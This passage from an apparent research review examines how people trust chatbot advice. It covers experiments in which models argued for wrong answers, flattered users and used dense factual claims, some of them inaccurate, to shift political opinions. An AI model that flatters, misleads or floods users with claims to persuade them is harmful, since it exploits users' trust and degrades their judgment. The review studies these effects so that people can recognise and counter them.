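| 4, another person | 123 adults | Yes | One they were sure about | 51% | 45% | |

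In Experiment 1, participants relied more on advisers with better records, but they still relied too much on the unhelpful one. After seeing it get all four previous questions wrong, 61% followed its advice on the fifth. With two-choice questions, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other option. Participants later rated this adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so they knew it was unreliable. Some of this reliance is explained by participants being unsure of their own answers. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of people would have switched by chance.

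Experiment 2 was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The adviser's record then made no difference. About nine in ten people followed its advice, whether it had been right four times or wrong four times.

Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, and confirmed the pattern. With feedback, people followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. The unhelpful adviser's lead is not statistically significant. With about 50 people in each group, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 30 points in favour of the unhelpful adviser to 10 points in favour of the helpful one. People may therefore follow the helpful adviser somewhat more even without feedback, but by much less than the 46 points seen with feedback.

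### A good record and a bad answer

On the last question of Experiment 3, the participants had the right answer and were 95% confident in it on average, but the adviser always argued for the wrong one. Of those who had learned to trust the helpful adviser, 67% gave up their correct answer because of it. Those who had learned to distrust the unhelpful adviser mostly kept theirs.

Deferring to the adviser was still reasonable given only what the feedback had shown these participants, which was that two of the four answers they had been surest of were wrong and that the adviser had been right about all four. They learned how far to trust the source, but not how to recognise a bad answer from a good source. In terms of the earlier distinction, their calibration improved but their discrimination remained poor.

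The design also made it unusually hard to judge the adviser without feedback. However accurate the adviser was, it agreed with two of the participant's first four answers and disagreed with the other two, and the participant was confident about all four. People therefore couldn't judge its accuracy by comparing its advice with what they thought they knew. A real chatbot that was always wrong would soon contradict something its user knew for certain, such as the name of their own street. Jones and colleagues' result applies best to subjects on which users have no reliable knowledge to check the answer against, though people often ask about such subjects.

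Even without feedback, participants sensed some of the errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with participants, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who resisted a false argument didn't become warier of the adviser. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

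Feedback may also work less well on ordinary chatbots, whose records are never as clear as four out of four or none out of four. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time gives five right answers in a row about a third of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A chatbot that is right 95% of the time will answer five questions in a row correctly 77% of the time. A user who has had five good answers can't tell whether they are using that chatbot or a somewhat less accurate one. To tell them apart reliably, the user would have to check dozens of answers to similar questions.

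### Human advisers

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues replaced the students with American adults from Prolific. Some talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, who had been told to argue for an assigned answer. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, before it had a track record, GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and human advisers 50%. Trust in GPT-5 started high, so good advice could raise it only a little, while mistakes could lower it.

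What GPT-5 wrote explains its lead better than a preference for advice from an AI does. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' and used mathematics far more often. Nobody told participants which kind of adviser they had. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% guessed correctly, but those who talked to a person were at chance, with 53% thinking it was an AI. They were about equally likely to follow the person's advice whether they thought it came from an AI (51%) or not (47%).

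The human advisers were not experts either. They defended randomly assigned answers to questions that most people find hard, and about half the time they had chosen the other answer themselves. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity". Such explanations may be why a perfect record helped them so little. The comparison is between a chatbot and a stranger who doesn't know the subject, so it has little bearing on whether people would follow a chatbot over their doctor.

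### Can people tell when the chatbot is right?

Jones and colleagues' data also allow a rough check on whether the poor discrimination in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments was a quirk of old models. They pooled the first and last conversations of all four experiments, leaving out those in which a record of right or wrong answers could have affected the result. When a language model disagreed with participants, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong. For a yes-or-no choice like this, the area under the curve is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected:

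(0.81 + 0.29) ÷ 2 = 0.55.

That is close to the 0.59 or 0.60 that people scored with GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. It isn't a true replication, because a yes-or-no choice loses the finer differences that a probability records, and these models were deliberately defending false answers, which chatbots don't do when they make ordinary mistakes. Still, the result gives no sign that newer models were easier to judge.

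People did better on questions where they were confident. At 50% confidence, a model was about one percentage point more likely to change their minds when it argued for the right answer than when it argued for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from people who had started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50 to 90%, the chance that a model would talk them out of it fell from 82 to 60%. For people who had started with a wrong answer, the chance fell only from 83 to 77%.

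Knowing a subject well therefore offers some protection, but confidence is a poor guide to whether someone knows the answer. When participants were at least 90% confident in an answer, they were wrong 45% of the time. The questions were chosen to be tricky, so people presumably judge their own knowledge better in daily life. Participants were also that confident in only 21% of their answers, and people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

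In the first three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder for the models to persuade. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability got more questions right on their own but were no harder to persuade.

### Flattery

Jones and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.5, to label the tactics in each conversation. After they controlled for other tactics, only flattery and misleading statements were associated with success. Flattery in the adviser's first message had the strongest link, multiplying the odds that the participant would end up agreeing by about 2.5. An increase of that size would raise agreement from 70% to about 85%.

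The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, however, so the cause could run the other way. The model may compliment participants more if they already sound persuadable. The researchers accounted for the length of each participant's opening message and whether it disagreed with the adviser, but they couldn't capture everything about its tone. Persuasion also doesn't require flattery. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5, and still persuaded most of them.

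In Experiment 3, some participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer without giving reasons. Overall, 17% of them followed the hint on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so the conversation itself contributed to people's trust. People also followed hints more often when the source had a good record, which shows that they can learn a source is usually right without any rapport or argument.

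Participants were much worse at working out why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, those with the unhelpful adviser rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the adviser had been told to mislead them every time. People who notice a chatbot's errors may therefore mistake them for honest ones when the company has decided to steer its customers.

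Each experiment lasted one session, and nobody earned more by answering correctly. Three of the four used students at a single American university. People might think harder with more at stake, and they might learn things from months of daily use that they can't learn from five short conversations. The questions were also like trivia, so people had little reason to defend their answers, and the very high rates of persuasion may not carry over to politics or religion.

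### How often do people check?

Checking a chatbot's answer gives people the kind of feedback that Jones and colleagues supplied. People who rarely check are unlikely to adjust their trust to the chatbot's accuracy.

Of people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the original sources. The share ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists. Fewer than half of the chatbot users who click through (44%) do so to verify the news, according to The Decoder, while 51% want more detail.

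People who trust AI-written answers in search engines report clicking the links in them more often than people who distrust them. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, based on surveys in six countries, found that 33% of people who see these answers say they always or often click the links, 37% sometimes do, and 28% rarely or never do. Among those who trust the answers, 46% always or often click, compared with 20% of those who distrust them. Perhaps people who trust the answers use the links to read further, while people who distrust them ignore both the answers and the links. Clicking may also create trust, if the pages usually support the answer.

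In Jones and colleagues' experiments, everyone in the feedback groups learned the truth whether or not they trusted the adviser. Outside the laboratory, people's trust influences what feedback they get. If people who distrust AI answers seldom look at the evidence, their distrust may persist after the answers have improved.

In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people from several countries on Prolific in May 2024. Of the 63 who had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, 12 (19%) said they had cross-checked the information, compared with 49.5% of those who had used search engines for health information. Because the chatbot group was small, its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 30%, but even 30% is well below the figure for search engines.

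This looks like overtrust, but chatbot users were less likely than search engine users to follow the advice (30 of 63, or 48%, compared with 63%). Some of those who didn't check may have asked out of curiosity, with no decision to make. Still, only 12 chatbot users checked, so at least 18 of the 30 who followed the advice did so without checking, or 29% of all chatbot users.

Participants mentioned verifying chatbot information with Google searches, reputable medical websites, and published papers or books. None mentioned asking a health professional, which was the most common check for information from search engines. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer on Google may now be comparing it with another language model's summary, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

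All these figures are self-reported, so the real rates could easily be lower.

### Trust and errors by brand

Two studies from 2025 allow a crude test of whether people trust more accurate AI products more. In May and June, journalists working with the EBU tested four products on questions about the news. In June and July, the Reuters Institute asked people in six countries which AI products they trusted, including these four.

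More people trust ChatGPT (29%) than Gemini (18%) or Copilot (12%), but many had never heard of Gemini or Copilot, or had no opinion of them. The Reuters Institute also gives net scores (trust minus distrust) of +12, +7 and +5. These imply that 17% distrust ChatGPT, 11% Gemini and 7% Copilot, so the comparison can leave out people with no view.

| Product | Trust it | Distrust it | Trust it, of those with a view | News answers with significant issues |
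| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 17% | 63% | 36% |
| Gemini | 18% | 11% | 62% | 76% |
| Copilot | 12% | 7% | 63% | 37% |

Among people who either trusted or distrusted a product, the three were equally trusted, though Gemini gave about twice as many answers with significant issues as the other two. ChatGPT leads in overall trust because it is better known. Perplexity had the fewest problems in the news test, but fewer than 10% of people trusted it, mainly because so few had heard of it.

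This is a very weak test. Three products are too few to establish a pattern, and the people who have a view of Copilot may differ from those who have a view of ChatGPT. The trust question was also general, while the accuracy test covered only news. Gemini's poor result came mostly from its handling of sources. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the other products. Someone who asks Gemini for recipes or help with a letter might never notice these problems. The figures therefore don't show whether people consider accuracy when they choose which products to trust.

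Researchers could test this better by asking people how often each product is right on a particular kind of question, then putting questions of that kind to the versions those people use. They could also separate people who have used several products from those who have used only one and have nothing to compare it with.

### Right answers that people reject

Participants in the same experiments sometimes trusted the model too little. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

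Their doubts had some basis. The models were right about half the time overall, and the answers people doubted were right less often than that. When the model was wrong, people found the right answer in 33 of 61 cases (54%), compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three remaining options. But they still did slightly worse than if they had kept every answer, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one.

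Undertrust was much stronger with Jones and colleagues' one-line hints. Without feedback, people followed a correct hint only 25% of the time when it contradicted their own answer. People whose hints were always correct, and who were told so after every question, didn't become more likely to follow them. In this group, 32% followed the first hint that contradicted their answer, and by the fourth question the figure was 28%.

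Participants' overconfidence in their own answers probably explains much of this. If a person and an adviser disagree about a two-choice question, and their errors are unrelated, the person should go with whichever of them is right more often on such questions. Someone who is 90% sure of an answer and judges the hint to be 80% reliable will keep the answer, which is reasonable given those estimates. But participants who felt at least 90% sure were right only 55% of the time, so they would have gained from following any source that was right more often than that. People who overrate themselves can therefore place too little trust in a chatbot even if they judge its reliability accurately.

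In full conversations, undertrust was a smaller problem than overtrust. In the same pooled conversations that gave an area of 0.55, when a language model disagreed with participants, they rejected 19% of its right answers and accepted 71% of its wrong ones. The models argued hard for their answers, which would reduce undertrust and increase overtrust. Ordinary chatbots don't usually argue this hard, and people don't use some of their right answers. In the Oxford medical trial, for example, people sometimes left out a condition that the chatbot had correctly named.

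These experiments also show every participant the advice, so they can't measure undertrust among people who never ask a chatbot. Some of these people have better sources and lose nothing by not asking. Others may be missing correct answers, and they get no feedback that could change their minds.

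## What would help people trust the right answers?

The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. A juror who hears rival medical witnesses has this problem, and so does a patient whose chatbot contradicts the doctor. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. All five are harder to use on chatbots, and researchers have tested ways to make up for some of the difficulties. A remedy works only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, because one that merely makes them warier will also lead them to reject right answers.

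### Arguments

Laypeople usually can't check an expert's technical claims, but Goldman suggests that they can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the first probably knows more. He warns that a quick, smooth delivery is a weaker sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can have it without knowing the subject. The problem is worse with chatbots, because a person needs time and some knowledge of the subject to invent a detailed case for a false claim, while a chatbot can write a polished case for either side in seconds.

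Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how explanations affect people's choices. They asked 308 American adults factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They also showed them answers from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

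| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.45 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.48 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.53 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.52 |

The first two areas are below 0.5, worse than guessing, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, likewise found that written reasoning made people more likely to follow the AI's wrong suggestions.

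Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. However, the contradictions arose by chance in three questions that may have been easier, which could account for the difference. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also put people off right answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which might help the many readers who miss them.

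### Agreement and sources

Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask another chatbot. Goldman explains that a second source adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree with the first source when that source is right than when it is wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, agreement from a thousand of them adds no evidence to the guru's own opinion.

Suppose that a yes-or-no question starts at even odds and that two chatbots are each right 80% of the time. If the first answers "yes", the odds in favour of "yes" are 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1. If the second makes its mistakes independently and also answers "yes", the odds become

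4 × 4 = 16 to 1,

a probability of 94%. If the second always gives the same answer as the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. In between, suppose that the second agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The odds are then

4 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 6 to 1,

or 86%. The second chatbot is still right 80% of the time, but its agreement is worth much less than an independent opinion.

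Chatbots share errors because they learn from much of the same text and search many of the same websites. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of benchmark questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Disagreement between chatbots is still a useful warning, since at least one of them must be wrong.

Links can lead the user to evidence that doesn't come from a language model. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones: acceptance of right answers rose by six points, and acceptance of wrong ones fell by ten. When an explanation was added too, acceptance of wrong answers rose most of the way back to its level for bare answers.

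The effect was modest partly because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that difference may be because more careful people are likelier to click. Links may also help less in everyday use, because the sources in this study were real and mostly accurate, unlike many of those in the EBU's news test.

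### Credentials and interests

Credentials are a form of appraisal by other experts. Goldman argues that if some people have proved their expertise, it is reasonable to expect those they train to have similar knowledge and methods. This reasoning is harder to apply to chatbots. Someone who passes a medical exam can usually also tell when a patient has left out something important, but the medical trials showed that a chatbot can pass and still fail to get the information it needs. The developer may also replace the model that passed.

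Published test scores may also mean little to ordinary users. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), a review of the research, gives the example of a score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. It proposes simple summaries of how well a model is likely to perform, partly to correct mistaken guesses about what a chatbot that does well on one task can do on another.

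Laypeople can often discover interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Users know that companies want to sell their chatbots. But that motive is the same for every answer, so knowing it doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, except on subjects where the company has a particular stake, such as its rivals' products.

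A chatbot may also be biased towards the user's opinion, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes this as a particular risk for people who know little about the subject. If a chatbot agrees as readily when the user is wrong as when the user is right, its agreement is not evidence that the user is right. Users can partly avoid this bias by asking their question before giving their opinion.

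Chatbots can also seem attentive without being right. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, then gave everyone three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. This may be partly because their recommendations fitted their preferences better. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher, so a survey of trust would not have detected the change. Better follow-up questions might help patients describe their symptoms, but this result suggests they could also make patients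 less careful with the advice.

### Showing how sure the model is

Software can read the probabilities a chatbot's model assigns to its answers, a kind of evidence that a human expert can't offer. Steyvers and colleagues tested whether putting this measure of confidence into words would help. In their second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's actual confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they matched "not sure" to confidence of 65% or less and "sure" to confidence above 75%.

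| Model | Area, default explanations | Area, matched wording | Calibration error, default explanations | Calibration error, matched wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

(The calibration errors are for each group of participants as a whole. For GPT-3.5, this gives a slightly lower figure than the 0.29 found when the researchers split participants by how well they thought they knew each topic.)

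Matched wording improved discrimination as well as calibration. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 answers are wrong and the user has time to check 20. That user would catch seven or eight of the mistakes with an area of 0.69, compared with five or six with an area of 0.59.

These figures probably overstate the benefit a little, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. The area averaged 0.65 across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, which was still better than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and differently worded explanations gave similar results. But matched wording did not help people answer more of the exam questions correctly, so the benefit depends on being able to check the answers elsewhere.

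Labels in the interface have helped less. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of one conversation, with a right or wrong answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Different groups saw the answer with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, source icons and a sentence about confidence, or nothing added. The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so the labels did not indicate whether the answer was right.

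On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low confidence at 3.62, though the labels were meaningless. The same groups rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the labels affected their ratings about as much as whether the answers were right.

We can use these results to estimate the effect of perfectly accurate labels. If ratings follow bell curves, the difference between right and wrong answers corresponds to an area of about 0.55. If every right answer had a high label and every wrong one a low label, the two effects would add up to about 0.3 points, which would raise the area only slightly, to about 0.59. Labels might work better in regular use, because these participants saw only one answer, while those in the study by Steyvers and colleagues could compare "sure" with "not sure" across 40 answers.

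The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points if it was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. People who had seen a high-confidence label lost slightly more trust overall than those who had seen a low-confidence one.

People also disagree about what "confidence" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously described it as the chance that the answer is right, the share of the answer that is right, and how closely the answer follows its source. One person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked, which would make further checking seem unnecessary. Explaining the number in the label, for example as "about 85 in 100 answers like this are right", might avoid some of this confusion.

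### Warnings and lessons

The simplest remedy is a standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Because the same notice appears beside every answer, it doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a user accepts 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. A blanket warning might lower both rates by 20 points, while a more selective warning would mostly lower acceptance of wrong answers.

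| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.55 |
| Blanket warning | 56 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 0.55 |
| Selective warning | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 0.73 |

The blanket warning leads the user to reject four wrong answers and 16 right ones. If the user discards rejected answers, the warning is worthwhile only when accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as losing a right one. The warning becomes less useful as chatbots improve. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, it would lead the user to reject one wrong answer and 19 right ones. A user who checks doubtful answers instead of discarding them loses only time, so a warning works best where checking is easy.

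*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a notice like this on 400 people, who answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The study compared ordinary advice with advice that carried a disclaimer, advice with high-uncertainty words highlighted, and guidance that didn't state the answer. All three changes tended to reduce reliance on good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to rely on the model, and only on the logic questions. A disclaimer may therefore do more than the blanket warning in the table, perhaps because it prompts some people to reread an argument they can judge, whereas they can't recount the beans in a photograph.

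Lower trust has a similar drawback when people aren't given warnings. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong. Digital literacy helped people find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

A general notice would repeat what many users already know. In a survey by Ryser and colleagues, mostly of people in Germany and Switzerland, 82% had heard of hallucinations. Asked how experiencing hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large fall. A few seem to have lost trust during the survey, after seeing an example. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure, so their loss of trust extended to right answers as well as wrong ones.

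Training could teach people what to look for, but the results so far are mixed. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) gave secondary school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then had them solve maths puzzles with its suggestions, half of which were wrong. Students accepted about half of the wrong suggestions. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it made students ignore more of the correct suggestions. By contrast, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy course improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task.

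Higher AI literacy scores don't guarantee better judgment. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by playing the part of one scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but they did not rate themselves significantly better at recognising persuasion by AI.

Lessons can also improve the advice people get. Koyuturk and colleagues had 60 people rank items for a survival scenario, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training in how to write prompts. After the training, the assistant's advice repeated fewer of the users' wrong rankings, although errors from the conversation still carried over into the advice. People who receive better advice are not necessarily better at spotting the bad advice that remains.

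### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Many expert claims become easy to check later, even for people who lack the expert's knowledge. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse a century ahead, but anyone standing in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was right. A mechanic who repeatedly gets broken cars running again is unlikely to be guessing, because so many possible repairs wouldn't work.

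Chatbot users see some outcomes too, such as whether a recipe works or a form is accepted, and such feedback brought trust closer to reliability in Jones and colleagues' experiments. But one person tests only a few answers on each subject, and those answers often come from several versions of the product. Pooling many people's results solves the problem of small samples. If independent testers check 1,000 answers to one kind of question and find that 80% are right, the true figure for that kind of question is probably within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%.

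Publishing such figures by topic would help people most where error rates differ widely between topics. User B in the earlier example reached an area of 0.78 knowing only which group of answers was less reliable. People respond to published accuracy, at least in the laboratory. Ming Yin and colleagues (2019) told people how accurate a program was at predicting the outcomes of speed dates. The stated accuracy affected their trust, though its effect changed after they saw how the program actually performed.

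New York State has published death rates for heart surgery by hospital and surgeon since the early 1990s, adjusted for how ill the patients were. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that such report cards in New York and Pennsylvania led doctors and hospitals to avoid sicker patients. A developer could similarly improve a chatbot's published error rate by making the chatbot refuse hard questions, so the figures should include refusals.

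The EBU has already published independent tests of chatbots on news, Innovating for the Public Good on voting, and Vals AI on law. The results appear in separate reports, so a voter would have to find the one that covers their chatbot, and the developer may have changed the model by then. For these tests to help people decide which answers to trust, testers would need to repeat the same questions on each new version, and companies would need to show the results next to the relevant answers.

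Tools that show users how past advice turned out are most developed in forecasting, where every question eventually has an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores language models' predictions of future events once the outcomes are known and publishes a ranking that includes human forecasters. A consumer chatbot could similarly store a checkable claim, such as "your refund should arrive within three weeks", and later ask the user whether it was true. This would work for refunds and repairs, but less well for medical advice, because many illnesses clear up whatever the patient does. People harmed by the advice might also stop using the chatbot before it could ask them.

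## Does trust make chatbots more persuasive?

Trust may make a chatbot more persuasive by leading people to accept claims they would question elsewhere. But if people respond mainly to the arguments, a chatbot could also persuade users who don't trust it. Most experiments on chatbot persuasion have measured only how far a conversation moves opinion. A few recent ones have also varied what participants believe about the chatbot.

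### How far one conversation moves opinion

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025. It covers 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and then rated it again.

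The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. The points measure how strongly people agreed, not the share who changed sides. Someone who goes from 60 to 70, for example, has only become more convinced. People who disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Instructions and training mattered more than the size of the model. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%. In the most successful method, a second model predicted which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9,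 roughly the same as a version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the participant's opinions and background added less than one point.

The researchers paid their participants, few of whom would otherwise have spent nine minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot. The results therefore show what happens once people have such a conversation. Field experiments, one of which ran for eight weeks, are a better guide to how chatbots influence people in daily life.

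### More claims, and more false ones

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Across the strategies in the experiments, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions the researchers tried.

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 of these claims, and it rated 81% accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But claims were less accurate in the settings that persuaded best. The instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the experiments.

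The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive choices of model, training and instructions. The effect would be 15.9 points instead of 9.4. Each conversation would contain 22.1 claims instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would then be

22.1 × 29.7% ≈ 6.6,

compared with 0.9 in the average condition (5.6 × 16.0%). A gain of about 70% in persuasion would come with seven times as many inaccurate claims.

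The inaccuracies may be a side effect of the models making so many claims, rather than the reason they persuade. When the researchers instructed a large Llama model to make up information, it didn't become more persuasive. That test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, inaccurate claims didn't add to persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Either way, someone who reads 22 claims in nine minutes has little time to check any of them.

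### Newer models, advertisements and petitions

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, conversations with the models raised the share of people who thought illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models moved people by 13.6 points and an advertisement by 5.9, though the advertisement's figure is an adjusted result from an earlier study. The advertisements lasted a minute at most, while the median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, so the models' advantage per minute of attention may be small or nonexistent.

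Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, but the gaps were modest. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4 moved people by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8. Telling the models to concentrate on information made GPT-4.1 less persuasive (12.7 points instead of 17.1) but made the other three models in that experiment slightly more persuasive.

People don't always act on their opinions, and they sometimes act without changing them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 ask people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points,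 compared with a non-political conversation.

The conversations that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures, though among the best at raising support for the petition. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. In the first experiment, the effects on opinion and on signing had almost no correlation across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. With so few combinations, the true correlation could still be moderate, anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

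Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Supporters don't need to accept new facts from the chatbot before signing, so trust in its accuracy may matter less for getting people to sign. Signing a petition is also easy, and the effect on actions that take more time or money could be much smaller.

### Conspiracy theories and economic misconceptions

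Chatbots can also persuade people to give up false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and most then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it. The rest, a control group, discussed a neutral topic. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The drop was about 20% and showed no sign of fading after two months.

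Psychologists had often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it satisfies, such as a feeling of control. If they were right, evidence would do little to change believers' minds. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier rebuttals had failed because they didn't address each believer's particular reasons, which a chatbot can do for almost any conspiracy theory. GPT-4 Turbo also persuaded people without relying on false claims. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of its claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

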